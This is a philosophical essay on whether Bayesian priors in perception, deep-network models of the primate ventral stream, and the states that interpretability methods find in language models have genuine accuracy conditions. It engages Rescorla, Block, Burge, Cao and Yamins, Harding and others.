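Block concludes that natural selection produced plants that behave as if they represented averages and uncertainty, and that it may have done the same with our perceptual systems. Rescorla agrees about the plants. They respond to objective probabilities, meaning how often a pot is rich or poor, just as a machine could respond to how often a coin lands heads without having degrees of belief. We could say that a lectern stays put because it is confident of being in the best place, but this adds nothing to the physical explanation. Nobody has specified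 a prior and a likelihood for root growth, let alone used them to explain several phenomena, as Weiss and colleagues did for motion. Rescorla takes such explanatory success as a reason to believe in priors, just as the success of physics is a reason to believe in subatomic particles.

He is right that the evidence is much better for perception than for peas. But success supports a proposed mechanism only to the extent that other mechanisms would have done worse. Colombo and Seriès note that Hodgkin and Huxley, whose 1952 equations describe how a nerve cell fires, denied that the equations' success was evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. A visual system with a built-in constant instead of a prior would perceive the rhombus the same way. To tell the two apart, we need to know how perception responds when the environment changes.

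### Altered priors

Perceivers often respond differently to the same stimulus after a short time in new conditions. Rescorla cites a study, co-written by Seriès, in which people perceived motion differently after seeing fast-moving stimuli. A realist can say that the prior shifts to match the new conditions. An instrumentalist can record the change but, Rescorla argues, has no principled reason to expect it. He calls this the argument from altered priors.

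One of his examples is an experiment by Petzschner and Glasauer (2011). In virtual reality, people travelled a set distance in a straight line and then tried to travel the same distance again. In each session, the distances came from a short, medium or long range. People's responses were biased towards the session's average, so they would tend to overshoot a given distance in a session of long distances and undershoot it in a session of short ones. Petzschner and Glasauer explain the bias with a prior that the system updates after every trial. Apart from a few practice trials, people received no feedback, so they can't have learned the bias through rewards.

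Block answers that whatever simulates the effects of priors might also simulate the effects of a change in priors. Rescorla again asks for a specific explanation that is at least as good as the realist one. For the basic effect, it isn't difficult to find one. Suppose the navigation system keeps a running average *m* of the distances so far and mixes it with the current measurement *y*:

estimate = *w* × *y* + (1 − *w*) × *m*

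Suppose a system estimates distance by giving its current measurement a weight of *w* and a running average a weight of 1 − *w*. If *w* is 0.7 and the measurement is 10 m, the estimate is 11.5 m when the running average is 15 m and 9.1 m when it is 7 m. The system's estimates shift towards the session's average without feedback, and nothing in the system assigns a probability to a distance.

Rescorla could reply that *m* and *w* amount to a prior, since a Gaussian prior with mean *m* gives the same formula. This would be a good reply if *w* changed as the width of a prior requires, getting smaller when the measurement becomes noisier and larger when the distances in a session vary more. A fixed *w* does neither, so the bias towards the average doesn't by itself favour realism. The realist needs evidence that people also keep track of how much the distances vary and use this in new combinations.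 Maloney and Mamassian's test would measure whether they do.

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) come closer to such a test. A disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a dent, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The researchers trained people on shapes they could both see and touch, and the felt shapes indicated that the light came from a different direction. Afterwards, people's judgements of shape from shading shifted to suit the new direction, as did their judgements of lightness in another task. Colombo and Seriès mention this study as one of the few exceptions to their complaint about transfer.

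Feedback from touch could explain why people's judgements of shape changed, but their judgements of lightness also changed, and they hadn't practised those. The obvious explanation is that both judgements depend on one assumption about where the light comes from. For example, suppose a surface sends 40 units of light to the eye. If light from the originally assumed direction would give the surface 50 units, it should look light, with a reflectance of 80 percent. If light from the newly assumed direction would give it 80 units, it should look mid-grey, with a reflectance of 50 percent.

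Block's answer is much less convincing here, because a simulation that covers both tasks would need something that plays the role of the light's direction. But this could be a single direction that the system adjusts with experience, rather than a distribution that gives every direction some probability. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for Rescorla's claim that the visual system represents the environment than for his claim that it has credal states.

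### Priors as wiring

Nico Orlandi would deny even that the assumption about light is a representation. In *The Innocent Eye* (2014), Orlandi defended an ecological reading on which the visual system developed where light usually comes from above, and this shaped its connections so that certain patterns of shading lead perceivers to see a bump. On this reading, the modellers' prior is just this tendency, which represents nothing, although the resulting percept does represent something. Orlandi thus agrees with Block about the percept, and offers an explanation of why a system without represented priors would behave as if it had them.

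Orlandi also objects that Bayesian models rely on priors whose origin they don't explain. Rescorla replies that a theory can be incomplete and still explain a great deal. Newton didn't explain how objects come to have their masses, and Darwin didn't know how inheritance works. This is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't show that priors are states rather than wiring.

The argument from altered priors is more relevant, because it depends on whether tendencies that the environment has wired in can change within an hour. Wiring can change quickly. Our eyes, for example, become more sensitive after a few minutes in the dark, and we don't explain this as the revision of a hypothesis. The transfer from shape to lightness is harder for Orlandi to explain, because two separate tendencies would have to change together, each to suit the same new direction of light. If both tasks instead use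 a common part of the system, which changes to suit the direction of the light, then calling that part "wiring" doesn't show that it represents nothing.

In *Vision and Abstraction*, Mole and Zhao (2016) use experiments on how the visual system responds to abstract regularities to argue against Orlandi. They accept Orlandi's standard for what counts as a representation, and argue that the visual system meets it when it picks up these regularities. They also argue that the visual system uses the resulting representations to produce visual experiences, so the effects aren't only due to attention or memory. If they are right, vision uses some representations to form the percept. This doesn't show that every prior in a successful model is one of these representations, and a system can represent a regularity without assigning it a probability.

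### Two neural codes

If perceivers have credal states, their brains must store them somehow. A brain can't list a probability for every range of speeds, because there are infinitely many ranges. Rescorla describes two main proposals for how a brain could store probabilities without such a list.

In a parametric code, the brain stores a few numbers that fix the distribution, such as its mean and variance. Each cell has a preferred value, and each time it fires counts as a vote for that value. In one version, the mean of the distribution is the average vote, and the variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes. Suppose the cells for a ridge's seen height produce 40 votes averaging 58 mm, and the cells for its felt height produce 10 votes averaging 52 mm. The brain can combine the senses correctly just by adding the votes together, which gives 50 votes averaging 56.8 mm. This is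 the best estimate because vision has four times as many votes, hence a quarter of the variance, and should get four times the weight.

In 2006, Ma and colleagues proposed a code of this type that relies on the variation in how often cortical cells fire in response to the same stimulus. Colombo and Seriès explain that if the brain uses this code, cells that respond to both sight and touch should respond to the two together with the sum of their responses to each alone. Behavioural experiments can't test this prediction directly, so confirming it could persuade an instrumentalist.

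In a sampling code, a cell's state at a given moment, such as its membrane voltage, counts as one sample. If the voltage had a 70 percent chance of being in the range for "white" and a 30 percent chance of being in the range for "black", the brain would be assigning those probabilities to the two hypotheses. The cell's fluctuations over time would encode the uncertainty, whereas in the parametric code the total number of votes encodes it.

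According to Rescorla, both proposals are biologically plausible but neither is well confirmed. He adds that looking for such codes presupposes realism, since it would be a waste of time if there were no priors. But looking for something can be a sensible way to find out whether it exists. Astronomers once looked for a planet inside Mercury's orbit and learned that there wasn't one.

If researchers confirmed that cells add their activity as Ma and colleagues predict, we would learn a lot about the mechanism, but Block could still ask whether the brain uses that activity as probabilities. A scientist can calculate a distribution from the activity of many cells, but Block writes that in the brain "there is no inner eye that looks at populations". The addition gives vision more weight when the view is clear because the visual cells then fire more, and no later cell has to use the variance for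 anything else. The case for credal states would be stronger if the total activity also affected other behaviour while the estimate stayed the same. For example, someone might take a second look before reaching for the ridge when the activity was lower.

Even then, the code alone wouldn't show that the votes are about the heights of ridges. Researchers find a cell's preferred value by presenting ridges of known heights and recording which height makes it fire most. Egan would accept that this establishes a correlation but would still say that the content "58 mm" belongs to the gloss.

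## Deep networks as models of the primate ventral stream

Researchers can find out which heights make a cell fire, but they can also compare the cell's firing with the activations of an artificial network that receives the same pictures. They do this mostly for the ventral stream, a series of areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through an area called V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Some networks predict the activity of these cells well enough that many neuroscientists use them as models of the ventral stream. This suggests a way to extend Burge's conclusion from perceivers to networks:

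1. The science of the ventral stream attributes accuracy conditions to its states.
2. Certain trained networks are good models of the ventral stream.
3. A good model shares the explanatory kinds of what it models, meaning the kinds of state that explanations of the original rely on.
4. So these networks have states with accuracy conditions.

On this "inheritance argument", the networks get their accuracy conditions from the brains they resemble.

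### Cells that respond to faces and people who see them

Burge's evidence comes from perceptual psychology, where experiments are about how things look to somebody. Scientists who study the ventral stream mostly record from cells, and it is less clear that they treat a cell's activity as accurate or inaccurate. In Favela and Machery's survey, neuroscientists on average would not say that a face area misrepresents when it responds to a house. Cao and Yamins (2021) write in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that claims about what brain areas represent are partly claims about function. Saying that V1 cells represent edges, for example, helps us see how their responses contribute to recognising objects. Burge could accept this and still class the cells' activity as information registration.

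A medical case supports premise 1 better. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist et al., 2025) describes a patient with epilepsy who had electrodes over higher visual areas. When researchers stimulated a region that responds to faces, the patient saw illusory faces on top of whatever was in view. When they stimulated sites that respond to colour, the patient saw rainbows. It is natural to say that the patient saw a face where there was none, so activity in the ventral stream can put a person in an inaccurate state. But this state may belong to the patient and not to the cells, in which case a network that resembles only the cells might not have such states.

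### Fitting a network to a cell

To measure the match, researchers show an animal a set of pictures while electrodes record from its cells. They give the same pictures to a trained network and record the activations in one layer. For each cell, they find the weighted sum of these activations that best fits the cell's firing. They then use the same weights to predict the cell's response to pictures left out of the fit.

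Suppose a layer has only two units and the best weights are 5 and 2. If a new picture produces activations of 3 and 1, the predicted response is 5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 17 spikes. If another produces activations of 1 and 4, the prediction is 13 spikes. The network's score is the share of the variation in the cell's actual responses that these predictions explain. A cell's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next, so researchers usually correct the score for this noise.

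Yamins and colleagues (2014) made the method famous with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from V4 and IT in two macaques while showing them 5,760 pictures of 64 objects from eight categories, such as cars, faces and fruit. The objects appeared in many positions, sizes and orientations against unrelated backgrounds. The network had been trained to categorise objects, without using any neural recordings. Its top layer explained just under half of the variance in IT that wasn't noise, about twice as much as the best earlier models. An intermediate layer predicted V4 better than the top layer did.

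Cao and Yamins report that several controls did worse at predicting IT, including untrained networks, layers that corresponded to other brain areas, and cells from other brain areas. Another was an "ideal observer", which had the correct category of every object. It predicted IT less well than a network that has to work out the category from the pixels and sometimes fails, so cells in IT do more than signal the category.

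Researchers can do this fitting without judging whether the monkey or the network got anything right. If a monkey mistook a car for a plane, they would fit its cells in the same way, and a network that made the same mistake could score just as well. The method also works for cells that Burge thinks represent nothing. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that networks trained on recordings can approximate the circuits of a salamander's retina. If Burge is right about such cells, a network can predict cells very well even when they have no accuracy conditions for it to inherit. A high score can support premise 2, but the argument still needs premise 3.

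### Better classifiers and worse models

For some years, networks that classified objects more accurately also predicted IT better, but Linsley and colleagues find that this is no longer true. They compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with their results on Brain-Score, a public ranking that includes the recordings Yamins and colleagues used. Networks improved as models of IT until they reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained about half of the variance. Beyond that point, more accurate networks have tended to be worse models.

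Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal with other recordings and hundreds of other networks. Of these networks, 111 classified objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, from 2023, predicted IT no better than a network from 2019.

One study suggests that accurate networks now use different features from the ones people use. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The match improved with accuracy up to a point and then got worse, as networks came to rely on things like background texture. Networks trained to use the parts people had marked also became better at predicting responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT).

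Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reach a similar result by another method. If the task is to tell cars from planes, they find the combination of cells in one monkey that best separates the two categories, which gives every picture a score for how car-like it is. They do the same for a second monkey or a network and check whether the scores agree *within* a category, for example, whether cars that are unusually plane-like for one are also unusually plane-like for the other. The correlation between two monkeys was 0.57. The average correlation between 43 networks and the monkeys was only 0.29, and it was lower for networks that were more accurate on ImageNet.

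These findings do not refute premise 2, which is only about certain networks. A defender can choose a network near the peak, or one trained to use human-like features. But Qian and colleagues' result suggests that when a network explains half of the variance, some of the unexplained half matters for telling objects apart.

Prediction is also a fairly weak test, because two systems can have similar activity for different reasons. Mehrer and colleagues instead tried to change what monkeys chose. They used networks whose units lie on a sheet, with similar units close together as in the cortex, and simulated how current would spread from an electrode. A monkey saw one picture from a series of seven that changed gradually from one image into another, then chose which end of the series the picture resembled. The researchers used the networks to choose the pictures and the places in IT to stimulate.

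In the first experiment, sites with larger predicted effects tended to have larger actual effects in both monkeys (correlations of 0.58 and 0.53), but stimulation didn't significantly shift the monkeys' choices overall. In the second, choices shifted in the intended direction, but predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated (0.09). Only one monkey took part in the second experiment, because the other's implant was failing. If further work produces both results together, it will be much better evidence that networks and brains share a mechanism, though it will still be evidence about what makes monkeys choose one picture over another, not about whether they see the pictures accurately.

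### Cats, fur and controlled experiments

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object to the practice of ranking networks by how well they predict data. People call networks the best models of vision mainly because they classify photographs and predict human errors and brain activity better than other models do. Bowers and colleagues reply that this success does not show which features produce the good predictions.

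Nearly every photograph of a cat shows both a cat's shape and fur, so a unit that responds to fur will predict the responses of a cell that responds to the shape, even for new photographs. Their responses will differ only for images that separate the two features, such as a picture of a metal cat. This is a problem for the inheritance argument even if cells and units both represent something, because if the cell represents a cat's shape, the argument would give the same content to the unit that responds to fur.

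*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes one of these critics' examples. A network seems to classify objects as people do until the experimenter reverses the relation between an object's parts, so that the part that was above is now below. People then change their answer, but the network doesn't. The network was apparently using the parts alone, which had been enough to get the right answers in training.

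Bowers and colleagues want modellers to explain experiments that change one factor at a time, as psychologists' experiments usually do. Several replies accept part of this criticism. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) agrees that networks often reach human accuracy by different strategies, and that this problem is getting worse as networks grow. It argues that better data and learning algorithms can solve the problem. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework that researchers can extend and that has already helped them study individual psychological phenomena. Other defenders object that the critics offer no better model. That may be a good reason to keep using networks, but the inheritance argument works only if the network is a good model, and even the best available network might not be good enough.

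Some researchers have run the kind of test that Bowers and colleagues ask for. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that networks and people respond alike when experimenters vary the energy of a stimulus, and that a process psychologists had proposed for people also explains the networks' behaviour. This is better evidence than a high score on photographs. But the paper points out that the similarity might come from the stimulus itself rather than from anything specific to how networks work.

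Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, think that each such failure counts against a particular model as an answer to a particular question. A network might explain how cells tolerate changes in an object's position without explaining how people use the relations between the object's parts. This seems right, so premise 2 is incomplete until we say what the network is a good model of. For the inheritance argument, it has to be a good model of whatever makes the brain's states accurate or inaccurate.

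### Why a hard task might force a likeness

Yamins and colleagues' network predicted the responses of cells that played no part in its training. Cao and Yamins think this would be a remarkable coincidence unless the network and the brain were alike in some deeper way. They attribute the likeness to the task. Evolution and learning shaped the ventral stream to recognise objects, and training shaped the network to do something similar. If few mechanisms can do this, both processes will probably arrive at similar ones.

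An older example concerns V1, where many cells respond to edges at a particular angle. Olshausen and Field trained a simple network to transmit images with as little activity as possible, and it developed filters that respond much as those cells do, though nobody had built them in. We can then explain why V1 has such cells by pointing to what they are good for. Cao and Yamins accept that nobody can sum up a deep network in a short formula, but they think we can still understand it in this way. They compare their approach with Marr's question of why a system computes what it does.

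According to Cao and Yamins's "contravariance principle", the harder the task, the smaller the set of systems that can perform it. They call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. Many networks can tell a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories. They therefore advise researchers to train networks on realistic tasks rather than simplified ones.

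Cao and Yamins's principle is true by definition, as they say, but a smaller set of designs isn't necessarily a more uniform one. If ten designs out of a thousand can do the harder task, those ten may still differ greatly. Flying is hard, for example, and insects, birds and bats all do it with very different wings. Cao and Yamins don't claim that any task has a unique solution, and they regard their principle as a heuristic whose success has to be tested case by case.

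Linsley and colleagues note that networks trained without labels can also predict the ventral stream well, which makes it harder to conclude that object classification in particular shaped the brain. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans of people looking at pictures. These networks learned non-hierarchical representations, so a network need not copy the usual sequence of stages to predict the areas from V1 to V4.

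The most accurate networks have become worse models of the ventral stream even though they do better at a hard task, which also looks like a counterexample to the principle. Cao and Yamins can answer that it has become the wrong task. They expect similar solutions only when the tasks and constraints are similar, and primates did not evolve to classify internet photographs better than humans can. This is a fair answer, but it makes the principle less useful, because researchers need to know what the ventral stream is for before they can tell which network should resemble it.

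Explanation by task optimisation introduces a notion of success, which the fitting procedure lacks. A network can do its task well or badly, and it has the internal states it does partly because they helped it do well. But, as with Marr's constraints, explaining why a computation is useful doesn't show that content identifies the system's states. The usefulness of fins explains why they evolved in several lineages, but a fin isn't accurate or inaccurate. To show that a useful state is also an accurate one, we still have to answer Burge's objection that function is not enough for accuracy.

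### Networks that make human mistakes

Networks that reproduce human *misperceptions* might seem to support the inheritance argument better, since systematic errors were among the best evidence that perceivers have accuracy conditions. Shared errors are more informative than shared successes. Suppose two unrelated observers are each right about 90 percent of a set of pictures, and each picture has only two possible answers. They will agree on about 82 percent of the pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although they have only their accuracy in common. If they also make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance, they probably share something about how they process the pictures.

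Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory motion reproduced by deep neural networks trained for prediction*, trained a network to predict the next frame of videos that people filmed while moving. They then gave it "Rotating Snakes", a still picture whose coloured rings seem to turn. In the frames the network predicted, the rings shifted in the direction in which people see them turn. The network predicted no such motion for control pictures that look still to people.

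The likeness proved unreliable. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced the effect and then trained ten networks with the same design on the same videos. Only some of the ten reproduced the illusion, and none predicted motion in a greyscale version of the picture, although people see motion in that version too.

Even a network that reproduced the illusion perfectly might not be wrong about the same thing as a person. Training compares the network's prediction with the next frame, so any mistake is about an image, whereas a person looking at Rotating Snakes is wrong about rings printed on paper. In the terms of Burge's argument, the network's standard is proximal and the person's is distal. Training gives no reason to describe the predicted frame as standing for the scene that the camera films, since a network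 that predicted pixels without standing for any scene would do equally well.

In Storrs, Anderson and Fleming's *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* (2021), the errors do concern a distal property, gloss. The researchers trained networks to learn the statistical structure of computer-rendered pictures of surfaces, without gloss labels. The networks' activations nevertheless came to group the pictures by gloss and lighting. The researchers then fitted a simple read-out that estimated gloss from the activations. Its estimates were better predictors of how glossy people found each surface than the actual gloss was, or than networks trained to estimate the actual gloss. They also predicted cases where shape or lighting made people misjudge the material.

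This is a good explanation of why people make these errors, because it derives them from a way of learning that isn't aimed at estimating gloss. But it is hard to say that the *network* misjudged gloss. It had no output for gloss until the researchers added one, and they chose gloss because it interested them. For Egan's purposes, this is a very good example of content that comes from the theorist. People, by contrast, already use their estimates of gloss, for instance to avoid a wet patch on the floor.

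A study of two other materials, *Distinguishing mirror from glass*, raises a doubt about premise 1. It compares people with networks on pictures that people systematically misclassify. An ordinary network can outperform people at this task, while the network that best models people does badly, as they do. The paper suggests that perception in general may not aim at the best possible estimate of distal properties. This is close to Purves's view, but the study still counts calling a glass object a mirror as an error. A visual system can be wrong about a property even if evolution never made it good at estimating that property.

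It is also unclear when a failure to reproduce an illusion counts against a network. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, argue that we often don't know which human functions a model should capture, and so don't know what would falsify it. If an illusion is a by-product of some detail of the human eye, a good model of object recognition need not reproduce it. Designers can also build human quirks into a network by hand. Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision*, checked three networks against ten basic facts about human vision, such as how a background pattern can hide another pattern at a similar angle. The network whose designers had most closely copied the known stages of early vision did best.

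So reproducing human errors supports premise 2 better than a high prediction score does, but it doesn't support premise 3. When a person and a network give the same wrong answer, we need some standard for calling the network's answer wrong, and its resemblance to the person's answer doesn't supply one.

### A model of a perceiver or an instance of one

Premise 3 is false of models in general. A small wing in a wind tunnel is both a model of a wing and an actual wing, and it produces lift. A computer simulation of the same wing is only a model and produces no lift, however accurately it predicts the lift of a real one. Colaço and colleagues make the related point that modellers have to say which features of a network they attribute to the brain. A modeller may attribute the order of the network's stages to the brain, but not the number of units in a layer or the way the network learns.

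Unlike the simulated wing, though, a network actually does what it models. It sorts pictures as well as predicting how a brain would sort them, just as a simulated calculator really adds. Cao and Yamins insist on this feature and call such models "runnable". According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), their criterion for when a model explains how the brain works requires the model's parts to correspond to the brain's at some level of abstraction, but not to be identical. A network that meets this criterion shares a computation with the ventral stream, so it is itself an example of a system that computes in this way.

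On Burge's view, a system can share the brain's computation without sharing its accuracy conditions. If physical duplicates can differ in content, as in his example of the shadow and the crack, a network that matched every cell in IT could also differ from the brain in content, or have none. The networks in these studies receive image files and have no needs that seeing could serve. So someone who accepts premise 1 for Burge's reasons has a reason to doubt premise 3.

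A defender of the inheritance argument could instead adopt a theory on which the computation alone determines whether a state represents. Premise 3 would then be true of networks that compute in the same way as the brain. But the comparison with the brain would be unnecessary, since we could apply the theory directly to what the network computes.

Mehrer and colleagues' study shows how closely a network can model perception without clearly being an instance of it. They simulated a current in the part of their network that responds most to faces, and used a separate image generator to turn the resulting activations into pictures. In one picture, a cat's tail became a second face. The researchers compare this with the illusory faces that the patient with epilepsy saw. The resemblance is striking and may help engineers design implants for blind people. But the patient was looking at an object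 and saw a face that wasn't there, whereas the extra face in the simulation appeared in a picture the researchers had made to display the network's activity. Nothing in the study requires us to say that the network mistook the cat's tail for a face.

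## What explanations of trained networks attribute to them

A network doesn't have accuracy conditions just because it resembles a brain, but it might still have them. Burge's case that perceivers have them rests on vision scientists' explanations, which he argues would fail without them. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a trained network's weights and activations to explain how it produces its outputs. We can ask whether these explanations would also fail without accuracy conditions.

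The vocabulary of these explanations doesn't settle what they attribute to trained networks. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that researchers call practically any causal step between a network's input and output a representation. According to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, another popular term, "feature", sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, so it conflates vehicle and content.

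It is more useful to ask whether researchers have shown that they can decode some property of the input from a state, that the network uses this information, or that the state can be wrong about the property. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others.

### Decoding a property from a state

Researchers train a probe to test whether a network carries a particular kind of information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model (a network trained to predict the next word of a text) carries information about grammatical number. She runs many sentences through the model without changing its weights, saves the layer's activations at a particular word, and labels each set "singular" or "plural". She then trains a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations, and tests it on new sentences.

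Most probes are linear, so they only compute a weighted sum of the layer's activations. If the layer had just two activations, *a* and *b*, training might produce the score 2*a* − *b*, with positive scores for plural. If the word "these" produces activations of 3 and 1, its score is 5, so the probe classifies it as plural.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a complicated decoder can succeed even when the information is hard to use. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that a complicated enough decoder could work out what an object is from the signals leaving the retina, although the brain needs many more stages of processing to do so. A successful linear probe shows that the information is in a form that later layers could easily use.

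But information alone gives no notion of misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues' example is someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. Intuitively, the wearer's visual system misrepresents where the object is. The standard measure of how much information a state *R* carries about a property *z* is

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*)

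where *H*(*z*) is our uncertainty about the property and *H*(*z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. If the object is equally often on the left and on the right, *H*(*z*) is 1 bit. Suppose that without the glasses, state 1 always goes with "left" and state 2 with "right". Knowing the state then removes all the uncertainty, so the state carries 1 bit. With the glasses, state 1 goes with "right" and state 2 with "left", and the state still carries 1 bit. The measure depends only on how well we can predict the object's position from the state, so it is the same whether the person reaches correctly or not.

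The disjunction problem also returns. If part of the brain responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces, it carries reliable information about the presence of "a face or a face-like outlet", and its response to an outlet is then not an error. Baker and colleagues say we can speak of misrepresentation once we assume the system has a certain task, such as identifying other people. They add that this approach gives no way to settle disagreements about what the task is.

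Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, try to define misrepresentation through decoding. In one example, a person sees a rope and reports a snake. A "readout" extracts the answer "snake" from the person's neural activity, a "reference mapping" assigns the true answer "rope" to the scene, and the mismatch counts as misrepresentation. This definition is plausible when the readout is the person's own report, but it allows any readout. In their experiments on networks, the readout is an algorithm that searches for an input that would produce the given activations. If a researcher's probe classifies "these" as singular, the error may be in the probe rather than the network.

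### Changing an activation

A probe can also pick up information that the network does not use. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats a probe's success as an upper bound on the relevant information that the network could use. Researchers test whether the network does use it by changing the activations partway through a run, letting the remaining layers continue, and seeing how this affects the output.

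*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests editing a model's state for "these" from plural to singular and checking whether "apple" becomes a more likely continuation than "apples". With the probe above, the researcher could change the activations from (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which lowers the score from 5 to −5 and changes the probe's answer to "singular". If the model also starts to favour "apple", the probe has found something that affects what the model does.

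A well-known case is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on games of Othello. Probes could decode from its activations whether each square of the board was black, white or blank. Researchers then altered the activations that the probes relied on. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that these interventions worked, so the network was using the information about the board.

Other researchers erase information instead. One experiment on BERT, an older language model, removed information about grammatical number at different layers and measured how well the model still matched verbs to their subjects. Such results need careful interpretation because properties may occur together. English plural nouns, for instance, tend to be longer than their singulars, so removing whatever predicts number may also remove information about length. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosopher Jacqueline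 Harding has argued that one popular method of erasure can't distinguish the property researchers have in mind from others that accompany it.

### Testing whether a state can be wrong

In 2023 Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Several later works on interpretability adopt these criteria.

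Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe tests for information, use and misrepresentation. To test whether a pattern of activations carries information about a property, researchers train a probe to detect the property from the pattern. To test whether the network uses that information, they remove it and check that performance drops. To test for misrepresentation, they copy the activations from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it, and check that this predictably makes the network more likely to mistake the second input for one that has the property.

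*Language Models as Models of Language* describes a different test for misrepresentation. Researchers shift the activations so that the probe's prediction moves closer to the true label, and check whether the network performs better. This is more informative than copying because it can start from mistakes the network makes by itself. If correcting the activations also corrects the answer, they at least partly caused the mistake.

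However, a thermostat would pass both tests. It passes the copying test because warming its metal strip with a hairdryer in a cold room keeps the heating off, just as a warm room would. Correcting its state also improves performance: if sunlight on the thermostat has been keeping the heating off on a cold day, shading the strip brings the heating back on. Yet accuracy conditions for thermostats fail Burge's test of triviality. The two tests show that a state can occur without the property it usually goes with and still have its usual effects. Harding's criterion requires more than that if misrepresentation is to be an error in Burge's sense.

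One could accept that thermostats represent, but then showing that networks do too would not show much. Some philosophers leave out the misrepresentation criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about beliefs rather than grammatical properties, calls it redundant for its purposes. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, none of which mentions error. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

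Yetman also denies that representation requires success. Someone who lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost, but still has a map. He aims to show that language models sometimes do more than look up memorised answers, which only requires showing that they process information in a certain way. His argument can succeed even if none of the states involved is accurate or inaccurate.

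### A network that compares shapes

Explanations of how a network solves a task might need accuracy more than single probes do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. The answer is yes for a pair of squares and a pair of circles, and also for a square with a circle and a star with a triangle, because both pairs differ. The answer is no for a pair of squares and a star with a triangle.

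A simple procedure would solve the task in three steps. It uses one variable, *B*₁, to record whether the first two objects are the same, uses another, *B*₂, to record whether the second two are the same, and answers yes if *B*₁ and *B*₂ have the same value. To find out whether a network works this way, researchers look for a causal abstraction, which is a way of matching parts of the network to the procedure's variables so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

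For example, suppose the network receives the first two objects as numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂. One of its units computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, and both turn negative results into zero. If the objects are the same, both units are at 0. If *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, the first unit is at 0 and the second is at 1. We can therefore match this pair of units to *B*₁, with equal activations counting as "same".

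To test the match, we run the network on two squares and two circles, for which the answer is yes. Then we repeat the run, but replace the activations of the two units with those from a run on a square and a circle. In the simpler model, this amounts to switching *B*₁ to "different", which turns the answer into no. If the network's answer also changes to no, and the same holds for the other substitutions, the simpler model is an abstraction of the network. In symbols, the condition is

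τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here *L*ᵢ is the network after an intervention *i*, and *H* is the simpler model. The function ω translates each intervention on the network into one on the model, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the model's variables. We should get the same result whether we run the network with the intervention and translate its state, or translate the intervention and run the model with it.

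Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because they spread information over many units. An earlier study co-written by Geiger examined a network trained on this task and found no groups of units that matched the variables directly. It did find a match after rotating the space of activations, that is, replacing the activations with certain weighted sums of them.

We can't allow just any translation, though. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under a few mild assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if the translation can be as complicated as we like. Geiger and colleagues accept these matches as implementations, but they don't think all of them explain much. A good explanation should help us predict what the network will do with new inputs, such as arrows in place of shapes, and an overly complicated match is unlikely to do that.

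### Different shapes in the state for "same"

Geiger and colleagues then imagine a network that the simpler model matches almost perfectly. When given some pair of different objects, the network enters the state it ordinarily enters for identical ones, and so it gives the wrong answer. They find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the two objects as the same, and that this misrepresentation helps explain the wrong answer.

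Suppose that the pair is a hexagon and an octagon, and that the network makes this mistake in either position.

| First pair | Second pair | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon, octagon | Square, square | No | Yes |
| Hexagon, octagon | Square, circle | Yes | No |
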